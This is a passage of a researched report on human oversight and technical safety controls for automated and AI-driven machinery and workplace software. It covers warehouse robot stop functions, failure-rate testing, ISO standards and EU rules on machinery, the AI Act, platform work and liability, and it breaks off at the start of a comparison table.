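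Another option is to add a second operator. The NTSB found that when Uber removed the second operator, it took away a safeguard and gave the remaining operator more to do. After the crash, Uber put two people back in each car and began monitoring their attentiveness in real time, and the NTSB judged that these changes began to address the problem. A camera can show whether an operator is watching the road, but not whether the operator understands what is happening there.

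*Planted errors.* A company can insert cases with known mistakes into a reviewer's work and intercept them before they take effect. If the insurer added 100 such cases to its 10,000 monthly claims, the reviewer would see an error about once in 67 decisions instead of once in 200. The insurer could also estimate what share of errors the reviewer catches. If the reviewer caught 30 of the 100, the true rate would probably be between about 20% and 40%. The insurer can't calculate this rate from real errors alone, because it doesn't know how many went unnoticed.

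The evidence that planting errors keeps people alert is indirect. Parasuraman and colleagues found better detection when reliability varied, but they varied the reliability of the automation itself rather than planting errors. Bainbridge warns against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because the operator will stop trusting it. An insurer could reduce this risk by telling reviewers that it plants errors and by identifying each one afterwards. Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If they are all obvious, reviewers will learn to catch obvious errors and the measured detection rate will be too high.

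*Practice without automation* is the best-supported remedy. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as well established experimentally that occasionally returning control to the operator can prevent complacency. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in each shift, which would also preserve skill. If the Yokkaichi operators controlled the two valves for 20 minutes in each of three shifts, they would do so for one hour a day. Given the reported 40% saving, the column would use about 3% more of the steam concerned than under constant automation.

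Where manual control is too risky or too expensive, operators can practise on a simulator. Bainbridge says a simple one is enough to teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so she recommends teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses. Reviewers of office decisions could practise in a similar way by deciding some cases from the original documents, without seeing the system's answer.

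Making reviewers reach their own view first in every case can protect them from bad advice, but it may also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic advice improved doctors' accuracy when they received it before forming a hypothesis and made little difference afterwards.

Bainbridge wants alarms to detect rare events because people can't watch for them, but she warns that a mass of flashing red lights confuses operators. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 cases is faulty, and that an alarm detects 95% of faults but also goes off in 1% of normal cases. In 10,000 cases it goes off about 110 times, and only nine or ten of those alarms are real. People who find nothing wrong eleven times out of twelve will start to ignore it. If engineers reduce false alarms to 0.1% of normal cases but detection falls to 80%, the alarm goes off about 18 times, and eight of those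 alarms are real. It now misses two faults instead of none or one, so the change is worthwhile only if people respond to the 18 alarms much more reliably than they did to the 110.

Bainbridge also points out that an operator who has learned to rely on an alarm is unlikely to notice if it stops working, so she suggests "alarms on alarms" where an event must not be missed.

All these remedies depend on a person having time to respond. Manual shutdown may be adequate if the process can safely keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge considers a reliable automatic response necessary, whatever it costs. She concludes that nobody should build the process if engineers can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

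## Limits, stop functions and safety testing

A machine that can injure someone within a second has to stop automatically. Human oversight is too slow for this, because someone has to notice the problem and then act. Technical control is protection built into the equipment that works even when nobody is watching, such as a cut-off that keeps a tank from overheating.

In January 1979, Robert Williams climbed into a storage rack at a Ford factory in Michigan to fetch parts by hand, and the arm of a one-ton robotic transfer vehicle crushed him from behind. According to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026), half an hour passed before anyone found his body. A device that cut the vehicle's power when he climbed in would have worked with nobody else there, whereas closer supervision would have helped only if someone had been standing at the rack.

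In 1981, Kenji Urada did maintenance at a Japanese plant where unhooking the safety fence around a robot cut its power. Urada went over the fence instead, accidentally started the robot, and died. His colleagues didn't know that opening the fence would stop it. The plant's technical control protected only people who entered through the gate, and its human oversight failed because nobody had taught the workers how to use the controls.

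### Fixed limits around a learned component

Engineers can use a learned component without trusting it completely if they put a simpler system between it and the motors. Automation World's *Why Industrial Operators Need Open Platform Ecosystems For AI-Driven Robotics* describes an arrangement in which AI interprets the task, a controller manages the motion, and a safety system governs when and how the robot can move. The safety system compares a few measurements with limits on speed, force, position or temperature. If a measurement exceeds its limit, the system slows the machine or brings it to a safe state, a condition in which it poses no unacceptable danger. The interlocks at Yokkaichi are a version of this.

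An engineer can verify the safety layer without understanding the learned component, as long as the two are separate. If both rely on the same camera, one dirty lens can disable both. The safety layer therefore needs its own sensors and connection to the brakes.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from two international standards bodies, gives the most detailed guidance on these designs. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In one design, a monitor looks for unsafe behaviour and, if it finds any, switches to a conventional controller or turns the power off. In another, sometimes called a safety cage, a supervisor lets the learned component act freely within a safe range and blocks anything outside it. The range must be wide enough to leave the component more than a minimal choice, because otherwise the limits determine how the machine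 behaves and the company gains nothing from the learning.

The limit also has to allow for delay. For example, a learned controller might heat the cleaning tank, where the fluid must never go above 75 °C. If the hot element can still warm the fluid by 4 degrees after the power goes off, the cut-off has to trip at 71 °C or below. For harder cases, TR 5469 recommends control theory, which engineers use to calculate a set of conditions from which the conventional controller can always keep the system out of danger.

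### A person steps in front of a mobile robot

Suppose a mobile robot is travelling down a warehouse aisle at 1.5 metres per second. A worker steps out from behind a rack, 3 metres ahead, and stands still.

The learned component works from camera images. If it recognises the worker, the planner slows the robot and steers it round her. The safety layer checks the speed and distance throughout, but does not need to intervene.

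Now suppose the camera model misses her because she is carrying a large box. The robot keeps going, and after one second she is 1.5 metres away. At that distance, a laser scanner at the front detects an object inside its protective field, the area that must stay clear while the robot moves. The scanner does not classify the object. Its signal goes to a safety controller, which cuts the drive and applies the brakes whatever the planner wants. The stopping distance is

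$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where v is the speed, t is the time before the brakes act, and a is the deceleration. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, the robot travels 0.45 metres before braking and 0.75 metres while braking. It stops 30 centimetres from the worker.

This guarantee would fail if she walked towards the robot at 1 metre per second, because she would cover another 1.3 metres while it was stopping, and they would collide. The field would have to be at least 2.5 metres long to prevent that. If she stepped out only 1 metre ahead, the robot would hit her even with a perfect scanner, because it needs 1.2 metres to stop. Engineers can deal with blind corners by limiting the robot's speed near them. At 0.75 metres per second, it stops in about 41 centimetres.

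The speed limit works even if the camera model fails completely, but it also slows the robot when the corner is empty. Much of the commercial interest in learned safety systems comes from wanting to avoid such slowdowns.

### A camera model that triggers the brakes

The scanner stops the robot for both people and pallets. If the designers want the robot to brake for people but pass close to pallets at full speed, they could use the camera model to distinguish between them. The model would then be part of the safety function, because the robot would not brake for a person the model failed to recognise.

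One reason to use camera models is that they could detect hazards that laser scanners miss. Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety* reports that most current robots rely mainly on laser sensing in a single horizontal plane, so they can miss an overhead obstacle, something low on the floor, or a person who isn't standing upright. A camera model could recognise a worker kneeling beside a shelf. In principle, it could also distinguish a worker about to enter the aisle from one with her back to it, which no distance measurement can do.

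Several suppliers argued in 2026 that the change is necessary. The chipmaker NVIDIA launched a safety platform called Halos for Robotics, claiming that traditional safety methods no longer work once robots work outside cages. Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is building the platform into its system for detecting people. FORT Robotics (2026) offers a related approach that adds cameras mounted in the building, which it says would let robots work faster near people, with fewer costly slowdowns.

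These announcements are weak evidence of safety. NVIDIA cites over 7 million lines of safety-assessed code and more than 22,000 safety monitors from its work on cars. These figures indicate effort, but they do not measure how often a model fails to detect a warehouse worker. FORT describes its system as "safety-certifiable", which does not mean it has been certified.

EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* makes the opposing case. It accepts AI for navigation and routing but calls for an independent layer with defined, verifiable logic to stop the robot. It argues that nobody fully understands how a learned safety system will behave in every situation, and that such a system has no true fail-safe when it is wrong.

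The author's comparison of a robot's mistakes with a chatbot's invented facts is weaker than it looks, because a model that detects people does a much narrower job, and testers can measure how often it misses someone. The stronger point is that, although scanners also fail, engineers can usually trace those failures to known causes, such as a dirty window or a faulty circuit, and build in a check for each. They have no comparable list of causes for a trained network.

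David Brandt, the chief technology officer of Teradyne Robotics, takes a position between the two. He told Automation World that AI could improve the detection of people, but that the field is moving cautiously because safety is deterministic and AI is probabilistic. The contrast is slightly loose, since a frozen model normally gives the same output for the same input. The uncertainty is about which untested inputs it gets wrong.

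The scanner's blind spots are not a decisive argument for learned detection either. The same Automation World article covers an ultrasonic sensor from Sonair that detects obstacles at any height and is now available in a safety-certified version. A warehouse operator worried about kneeling workers could buy a better sensor, and would need software that recognises people only if the robot should treat them differently from objects.

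A company can therefore get some of the benefit at much less risk by letting the camera model add restrictions but never remove them. The robot brakes if the model detects a kneeling worker below the scanner's plane, and the scanner's limits still apply if the model detects nobody. If the model misses someone, the robot is still as safe as it was without the camera, assuming that people don't become careless because they expect the camera to detect them. However, the robot still stops for pallets. Letting it run faster or closer whenever the model detects nobody requires much stronger evidence, because safety then depends on the model being right.

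### What failure-free hours can show

Running the system and counting its failures can provide this evidence, but the time needed soon becomes impractical when failures are rare.

Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is

$$P(0)=e^{-\lambda n}$$

If a test ends without a failure, the true rate could still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. To find an upper limit at 95% confidence, they look for the rate at which such luck would have only a 5% chance:

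$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, testers who see no failures in 1,000 hours can claim a failure rate below about 3 per 1,000 hours. To claim a rate below one in a million per hour, they need 3 million failure-free hours. This takes about 3.4 years with 100 machines running day and night, for a total of 876,000 hours a year, or 7.5 years if each machine runs only 4,000 hours a year. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

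The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant, that the testers notice every failure, and that the test conditions resemble later use. The last assumption is especially likely to fail for a person detector, because an hour in an empty aisle does not test whether it detects people.

If someone steps in front of a robot once in 100 hours, the 3 million hours contain 30,000 encounters, and a clean record shows that the model misses fewer than about one person in 10,000. If the company moves the robot to a busier site with one encounter an hour, the same miss rate could produce up to 100 dangerous failures in a million hours instead of one. The model is no worse, but the evidence no longer supports the claim. Different clothing, lighting or racks could also change the miss rate itself. TR 5469 likewise makes any statistical limit on errors conditional on the test data being similar enough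 to the data in use.

Replacing the model also limits the evidence for each version. If the supplier replaces it every three months, 100 machines collect only 219,000 hours on each version, enough to claim a rate below about 14 per million hours. Hours from the old version count for the new one only if someone can show that the changes don't matter, which is difficult when every output of the network may have changed. Liang and Li (2026) propose versioned change management for AI in factories, along with plans for returning to an earlier state. Version records would at least let a plant tell how many hours each version had run.

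Testers can save time by staging encounters instead of waiting for them. Thirty thousand are feasible, particularly in simulation, and testers can include more of the rare and dangerous ones, as TR 5469 recommends. The encounters have to differ from one another, because a hundred consecutive video frames of one worker in one jacket are closer to a single trial than to a hundred. The model also has to respond to simulated workers much as it does to real ones, which only physical tests can establish.

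The same arithmetic applies to conventional safety equipment, but its makers don't rely on it alone. They can also calculate a failure rate from the known rates of the parts and test every branch of a short program. Developers of a learned detector can't divide the problem this way. According to TR 5469, they can't test the effect of each safety measure in the training data separately, and data added to reduce one risk may affect how the detector handles another.

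The layered design avoids much of this difficulty. Because the scanner protects people the navigation model misses, the company might settle for showing that the model misses fewer than one person in 100, which takes about 300 failure-free encounters. In a cautious design, the safety case does not rely on the model.

### What the technical standards ask for

ISO 13849, the main standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions by performance level. Each level corresponds to a range for the average rate of dangerous failures:

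| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 |
| b | 3 to 10 |
| c | 1 to 3 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 |

A risk assessment determines which level a function needs, based on how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the danger and whether they could avoid it. The one-in-a-million rate in the testing example is the upper limit for level d, a common level for robots.

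The calculated rate covers random hardware failures but not software faults. A camera and its computer could therefore meet the numerical limit for level d while the model running on them fails to detect people in yellow raincoats. A buyer should ask separately for evidence that the model detects people.

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation. The 2025 edition states the requirements for safety functions more explicitly than the 2011 edition, and includes the guidance on robots working alongside people, which used to be a separate document. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* says ISO 10218 was designed mainly for stationary arms with a fixed work zone. For mobile robots in warehouses, Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* points to ISO 3691-4:2023, which covers driverless industrial trucks.

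A certified robot can still be unsafe at a particular site. EHS Today reports that in 2018 a robot at a fulfilment centre in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. Over 50 workers needed treatment on site and 24 went to hospital. The robot had worked as designed, but its safety system did not account for what it was carrying. The American standard R15.08 now requires an assessment of each site before installation. The assessment would be necessary even for a robot with no learned component.

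None of these standards explains how to prove that a neural network is safe enough. TR 5469 makes a start by classifying learned components according to what they do. For the warehouse robot, its levels might look like this:

| Usage level | Role of the learned component | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes automatic decisions within a safety function | Camera model that triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Works within the safety system but makes no automatic decisions | Model that diagnoses faults in the scanner |
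| B1 and B2 | Helps only in developing the safety system | Model that helps engineers choose the protective field |
| C | Is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly | Route planner that changes how often the scanner stops the robot |
| D | Cannot affect safety, because of effective separation | Forecast of tomorrow's orders |

The report combines these levels with three classes of technology. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, while Class II needs additional methods, such as special tests and monitoring. For Class III, no sufficient set of methods was known when the report appeared in 2024. Deep networks are more likely to belong to Class II or III. In the report's example scheme, any component at levels A to C must finish learning before installation, so a person detector that keeps learning after installation would not qualify for those levels.

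This classification explains why the trade debate is hard to settle with a general statement about AI. A camera model that only adds stops might count as level C if its failure is not critical to the accepted level of risk. If the same model can cancel the scanner's stops, it is at level A1, and its suppliers have to show that it belongs to Class II and that their additional methods are sufficient.

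The testing company Nemko notes that TR 5469 is guidance, not mandatory requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. DIN, Germany's standards body, says work on the first part began in February 2025, and BSI, its British counterpart, describes the scope as unchanged. NVIDIA says it convenes the work on the new document. The company has relevant experience, but it also sells a platform whose market depends partly on what the requirements allow. The law, not these technical classes, determines whether a manufacturer must have an outside body certify its machine.

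### When stopping is dangerous

All the designs above assume that the machine has a safe state to go to. For a wheeled robot on a level floor, this is usually a standstill. An emergency stop cuts the power either at once or after bringing the machine to a controlled halt.

A stop button combines oversight with control, since a person decides to press it and the equipment ensures that the machine stops. It is of little use if nobody can reach it, for example because the vehicle is moving. Restarting a machine remotely can also be dangerous if the operator can't see a worker behind it. Automation World describes a product from the safety equipment maker IDEC that lets people stop a machine remotely but requires a manual reset before it can run again.

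A walking robot may have no simple safe state. It stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so if it loses power, it falls. Humanoid robots can weigh up to 150 pounds (68 kg), according to EHS Today, and one may be next to a worker or an exit when its battery runs out. An emergency stop that cuts the power could also make the robot fall and injure someone.

Machine Design suggests that humanoids should respond in proportion, by slowing down, changing route or pausing, instead of defaulting to a full emergency stop. This is sensible for ordinary encounters, but it makes safety depend on more equipment. A robot that pauses on two legs still needs working motors, sensors and a balance controller, any of which may have failed. If the balance controller is a learned component, it becomes part of the safety function.

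Designers could have the robot crouch before the power goes off and keep some battery charge in reserve for this. The reserve would help if the battery ran low, but not if a knee motor broke. Until there is a better answer, the dependable measure is to keep people out of the area where the robot could fall, which gives up much of the benefit of a robot built to work among them. Standards bodies are working on ISO 25785-1 for robots that have to balance actively.

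Interrupting a process can cause harm even when nothing can fall over. If a robot arm stops while holding a hot casting above a conveyor, the casting stays suspended there. If the gripper needs power to stay closed, cutting the power makes it drop the casting.

Office software has a similar problem. ServiceNow's *Using Graceful Stop functionality in RPA Hub* explains that stopping its software robots abruptly used to leave inconsistent data. Developers can now define a point where the robot stops safely and closes the programs it was using. Suppose someone stops the wholesaler's invoice agent after it has entered the €120 credit in the ledger but before it has marked the task as done. If a clerk restarts it from the beginning, it may credit the customer twice.

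UiPath's *Stopping a Process* distinguishes two commands for stopping a software robot, "Soft Stop" and "Kill". "Soft Stop" marks the process as one that should stop, and the running workflow can check for this mark. This gives the process time to finish properly, but it works only if the developer has built in the checks. A company therefore cannot rely on it to stop a process that is out of control, and still needs a forced stop and a way to repair whatever that leaves half done.

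### Withdrawing permission in mid-task

A company may want to stop a machine that is working properly and endangering no one. For example, a supervisor might cancel an order while a robot is stacking it on a pallet, or discover that the robot is working on the wrong pallet. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, distinguishes this kind of withdrawal of authorisation from a fault or a hazard.

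He proposes that companies define approved exit states in advance, because stopping halfway through a physical action can create risks of its own. For a robot that stacks boxes, the plan might be:

| Moment of withdrawal | Approved exit |
|---|---|
| Gripper still empty | Return to the parking position |
| Box in the air | Set the box down at the nearest approved place, then park |
| Box partly in the stack | Finish placing that box, then park |

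The robot needs to keep a little authority to carry out these exits. The company has to limit that authority, or "finish the current task" could turn into another hour of stacking. Gill-Lakhowal recommends recording who approved each exit, what authority the robot had throughout, and how long a withdrawal takes to reach the actuator. When a person is in the robot's path, the safety layer must stop the robot at once, even if the exit plan is to finish placing the box.

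Some machines already have suitable states to enter when someone withdraws permission. *Do Your Packaging Machines Speak the Same Language?* (Labs, 2024) describes PackML, a standard that gives packaging machines a common way to control and report their operating states, so that a whole line can behave as one machine. Gill-Lakhowal advises checking whether such existing states cover every point at which permission might be withdrawn.

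A non-binding draft at the IETF, which develops internet standards, proposes a check on commands that software agents send to industrial equipment. Before passing on a command, the equipment's gateway would verify that the agent has authority over that particular machine and, for risky actions, that a person has approved. If the authority is missing or invalid, the gateway would refuse the command. The draft forbids placing this check in the path of a safety function, so an expired permission could prevent an agent from raising a reactor's temperature but could never delay an emergency shutdown.

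Gill-Lakhowal suggests testing an exit plan by withdrawing authorisation at random points and comparing what the machine does with what the plan specifies. By the rule of three, 300 correct exits in a row would show that fewer than about one in 100 goes wrong. But random timing gives little evidence about short steps. If the box is partly in the stack for one second of a 60-second cycle, only about five of the 300 tests will fall in that second, so the testers should also time some withdrawals to fall within it.

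## Legal duties and responsibility for machine decisions

A robot may injure someone even if the company has carefully tested its stops and exits. Somebody then has to explain what happened, pay for the harm and prevent a repeat. It is fairly clear where to start if an operator pressed the wrong button, but less clear if the robot made an independent decision, because no person chose or approved the action.

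### The argument for a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Suppose the camera model on a warehouse robot fails to recognise a worker, and the robot hits her. The argument would run as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it.
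2. Nobody could foresee or control this action, because the robot's behaviour came from training and not from rules that somebody wrote.
3. The robot can't be responsible either, since it can't understand blame or pay compensation.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible.

The second premise is weak because this kind of accident is foreseeable, even though nobody could predict that the model would miss this worker at this moment. A developer who tested the model properly would know that it misses some people. If it misses one person in 1,000, and people step in front of the robot 50 times a day, it will miss somebody about every 20 days.

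Several firms made choices that affected how likely the accident was. The robot's manufacturer decided how to test the model and whether to add a laser scanner. The integrator, which installed the robot and adapted it to the site, set its speed near blind corners. The employer laid out the aisles, trained the staff and decided what to do after near misses. Each firm can be held responsible for its own choices, even though none of them chose the robot's final movement before the accident.

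If all three took every reasonable precaution and the robot still hit somebody, perhaps nobody deserves blame, as when a well-maintained lorry's tyre bursts. The law can still decide who pays compensation, for example by making manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. Matthias's argument therefore applies more strongly to blame than to compensation or duties to prevent accidents.

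In practice, evidence is often the harder problem. Each firm can blame the others, and the worker can't easily find out whether the model, the speed or the layout caused the accident.

Blame can also fall on the person nearest to the accident, whom the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. After the fatal Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, although investigators had criticised Uber's supervision as well as her distraction. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026), published in Social Europe by authors from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), argues that those who design, make and deploy the technology should remain responsible for the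 new risks.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

From 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. It places most duties on the manufacturer, who must assess the risks, reduce them and sign a declaration that the machine complies. By signing, the manufacturer assumes responsibility for compliance, even if an outside body has approved the machine.

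An integrator that connects a robot, a conveyor and a press so that they work as a single unit is also a manufacturer, because the combination itself counts as a machine. A company that builds a machine for its own use is its manufacturer too, and one that substantially modifies a machine takes on a manufacturer's duties for what it changed. These rules closely match the reply to Matthias, because they attach duties to earlier choices, whether or not anyone chose the machine's final action.

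Employers' duties come mainly from workplace safety laws, which require them to assess risks, provide suitable equipment and train staff, even if the robot they buy is certified.

### When an outside body must assess the machine

For most machinery, manufacturers check compliance themselves. However, a notified body must assess learned safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour". The meaning of that term is disputed. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The manufacturer can have it examine the design, approve the company's whole quality system, or check each machine individually.

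On the narrow reading, which leaves out frozen models, the rules for a learned component that detects people would be:

| Person detector | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Keeps learning, sold separately | A notified body |
| Keeps learning, built into a robot | A notified body, for the detection system only |
| Frozen, sold separately | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body |
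| Frozen, built into a robot | The manufacturer, unless the robot is on the list for another reason |

A product that meets a harmonised European standard is presumed compliant once the EU has published the standard's reference. As of August 2026, no such standard addressed AI under the Machinery Regulation, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe. Until one does, a frozen detector sold separately will probably need assessment by a notified body on either reading. The dispute therefore matters most for frozen detectors built into machines, since the narrow reading lets manufacturers assess their own work.

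### Keeping learned behaviour within limits

The European Union also requires self-evolving control systems to keep a machine within its "defined task and movement space". If the manufacturer has defined a robot's area as aisles 1 to 12, a learned route planner must not send it through the loading bay, even to save time.

The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. For example, a robot that learns that people usually step aside must not shorten its protective field in response. People must be able to correct the machine at all times so that it stays safe.

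The regulation also requires software-based safety systems in self-evolving machinery to record data on their safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. A log of the safety software versions loaded after sale must cover five years. Both records serve only to prove compliance to an authority that gives reasons for requesting them. They could help an inspector reconstruct the warehouse accident, but this provision gives the worker no right to see them.

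Some requirements concern the people who work with the machine. Designers have to avoid monitoring tasks that need long concentration, which fits Bainbridge's warning about watching a display where little happens. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also make clear to operators what it is going to do and why. A lamp could show which way a robot will turn, but explaining why a neural network chose that turn is much harder.

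### Supervising mobile machinery from a distance

The EU combines human oversight with technical control most clearly in its rules for autonomous mobile machinery. These are mobile machines with a mode in which all essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent involvement. Where relevant, they must have a supervisory function that lets a person monitor them remotely and receive alerts.

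The supervisor can use the supervisory function only to stop or start the machine, or to move it to a safe position and state. These commands must work only if the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or by camera, and the machine's protective devices are operational. The machine must not run when the supervisory function is inactive.

The supervisor is on the loop, but the machine's basic safety does not depend on their attention. Its control system must perform the safety functions even while following remote orders. Depending on the risk assessment, the machine must also work in an enclosed and protected zone, detect nearby people and obstacles, or both.

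This division of work is sensible because people are poor at monitoring reliable systems. But the regulation doesn't limit how many machines one person can supervise, so an employer who assigns 40 robots to one supervisor has to consider how many alerts could arrive at once.

### What moving machinery to Section B changed

The AI Act would have added another set of duties. It treats AI as high-risk if the AI is a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law also requires third-party assessment. For products listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the high-risk rules apply alongside the product law. For products listed in Section B, most of the Act does not apply directly, and matching requirements have to go into the product law instead.

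In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. The European Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, a binding measure that it adopts under powers from the Parliament and the Council. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

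The Commission has to carry over the AI Act's relevant rules on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The list does not include Article 26, which sets out duties for companies that use high-risk systems. The transfer will therefore strengthen manufacturers' duties, while the duties of employers who use such machines will still come mainly from general workplace safety law.

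#### The manufacturers' complaint about double assessment

Manufacturers mainly argued that the rules could require duplicate assessments. EUROGIP explains that a company could have had to assess an AI safety component under the AI Act and then assess the complete machine, including that component, under the Machinery Regulation. In principle, the change removes the separate AI Act assessment.

It is hard to tell how much this saves. In the recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744), lawmakers accept that the two laws might overlap, but point out that the AI Act already let companies build AI checks into their existing risk and quality procedures. The manufacturers' associations published cost estimates of more than €1 million per platform architecture and up to €5 million extra for some firms, but IBF Solutions reports these in connection with cybersecurity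 rules. They don't measure the cost of assessing AI twice.

#### The unions' complaint about a gap

An ETUC article in Social Europe describes a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague, so the driver has to brake at the last moment. No warning explains the failure, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model caused it. The article warns that machinery will lack equivalent AI-specific rules until 2028, and that standards can't create protections missing from the law.

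Regulation 2026/1744 also postponed the high-risk rules for every other product in Annex I from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. If machinery had stayed in Section A, its AI-specific rules would have started on the later date too. The postponement therefore delayed protection by a year, and on paper the move to Section B added no further delay.

Before the move, the rules would have started automatically under Section A, even if the Commission was late. Now they depend on a delegated act that doesn't yet exist. The Parliament and the Council have two months to object to the act, and either can extend that period by two months. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to adopt the act by about the beginning of April 2028, and manufacturers would want to see it well before that.

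ETUC also worries that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems such as the forklift's brakes. The recitals tie the definition to the provider's stated purpose and leave out systems meant only for user assistance or convenience. A brake sold to prevent collisions should still qualify, but a supplier might avoid the definition by describing much the same product as a driver aid.

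#### The position in December 2026

In December 2026, the Machinery Regulation was a few weeks from taking effect, and there was no public sign that the Commission had adopted the delegated act. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can show compliance using harmonised standards written for the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that only one of these standards was available. It covers quality management at organisations that provide AI systems, so it doesn't help much in judging whether a detector recognises a kneeling worker. The standards bodies had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

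Companies shouldn't count on another postponement. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that lawmakers set fixed dates that don't depend on when the standards appear.

### Systems that recruit, direct and evaluate workers

Software that manages people can be high-risk under the AI Act even if it is not part of a machine. The Act lists as high-risk systems used for recruiting and selecting staff, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, and monitoring or evaluating performance. The high-risk rules for these uses were originally due in August 2026 but now apply from 2 December 2027.

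Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits and output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias.

Article 26 requires an employer using a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

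Suppose a recruitment program ranks 400 applicants and a manager interviews the top ten. To satisfy Article 14, the provider might let the manager see the documents behind a score and move an applicant up. Article 26 requires the employer to choose someone who knows the job and give that person real authority to change the list. But if the manager has one four-hour afternoon to review all 400 applications, that leaves about 36 seconds for each, which is hardly enough for oversight.

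Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) describes draft Commission guidance under which a system's classification as high-risk depends on its actual influence on employment decisions. A system can therefore still be high-risk when a person signs off on the final decision. In the example, the program effectively rejects 390 people even though the manager makes every job offer.

The new transitional rule makes a large exception for older products. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date falls under these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union applies this by type and model, so a supplier that sells one copy of a recruitment program in November 2027 can still sell identical copies in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. The exemption also covers companies that use the system, so their employees may wait much longer than December 2027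 for the protections of Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

EU data protection law already restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have serious effects on people. Where it permits such decisions, it often entitles the people affected to human intervention. The AI Act has prohibited most emotion recognition at work since February 2025. Companies also had a duty to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but in July 2026 lawmakers weakened it to a duty to take measures that help staff develop this knowledge.

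#### Human review on work platforms

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for people who find work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A platform must have a human decide whether to restrict, suspend or close someone's account. It must also have enough competent staff to oversee its automated systems, and protect those staff from punishment for overruling an automated decision.

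People who work through a platform can ask for an explanation of any automated decision that significantly affects them and discuss it with a contact person. For serious decisions, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the person asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. It must correct or compensate for a decision that violated the person's rights.

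These rights also apply to people who are genuinely self-employed. A warehouse employee whose shifts come from similar software has them only if the employer is a digital labour platform. Two weeks is a long time to wait for a review when a courier has lost all income from an account, so the requirement that a person make the original decision may matter more.

#### What managers told the OECD

The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) gives some idea of how unclear accountability is inside companies. It surveyed more than 6,000 managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. About 90% of the American firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan.

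Most managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds of those whose firms used them had at least one concern about whether the tools were trustworthy. Just over a quarter said it was unclear who was accountable if a tool made a wrong decision. Similar shares found the tools' logic hard to follow or thought the tools did not adequately protect workers' health.

The survey covered ordinary software as well as AI, so it doesn't show that machine learning caused the uncertainty. It also records managers' opinions, and workers might report more problems or different ones. Even so, employees are likely to approach these managers about a bad shift or evaluation. Article 26 would make an employer appoint someone to oversee a high-risk tool, but the employer would still have to tell employees who can reverse the tool's decisions.

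### What changes for an injured worker

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. A robot already in service on 1 December remains under the directive from 1985. Under both, a manufacturer is liable for injury caused by a defective product even if it was not careless. The new rules deal more directly with software and with the difficulty of proving a claim:

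| Question | 1985 directive | Revised directive |
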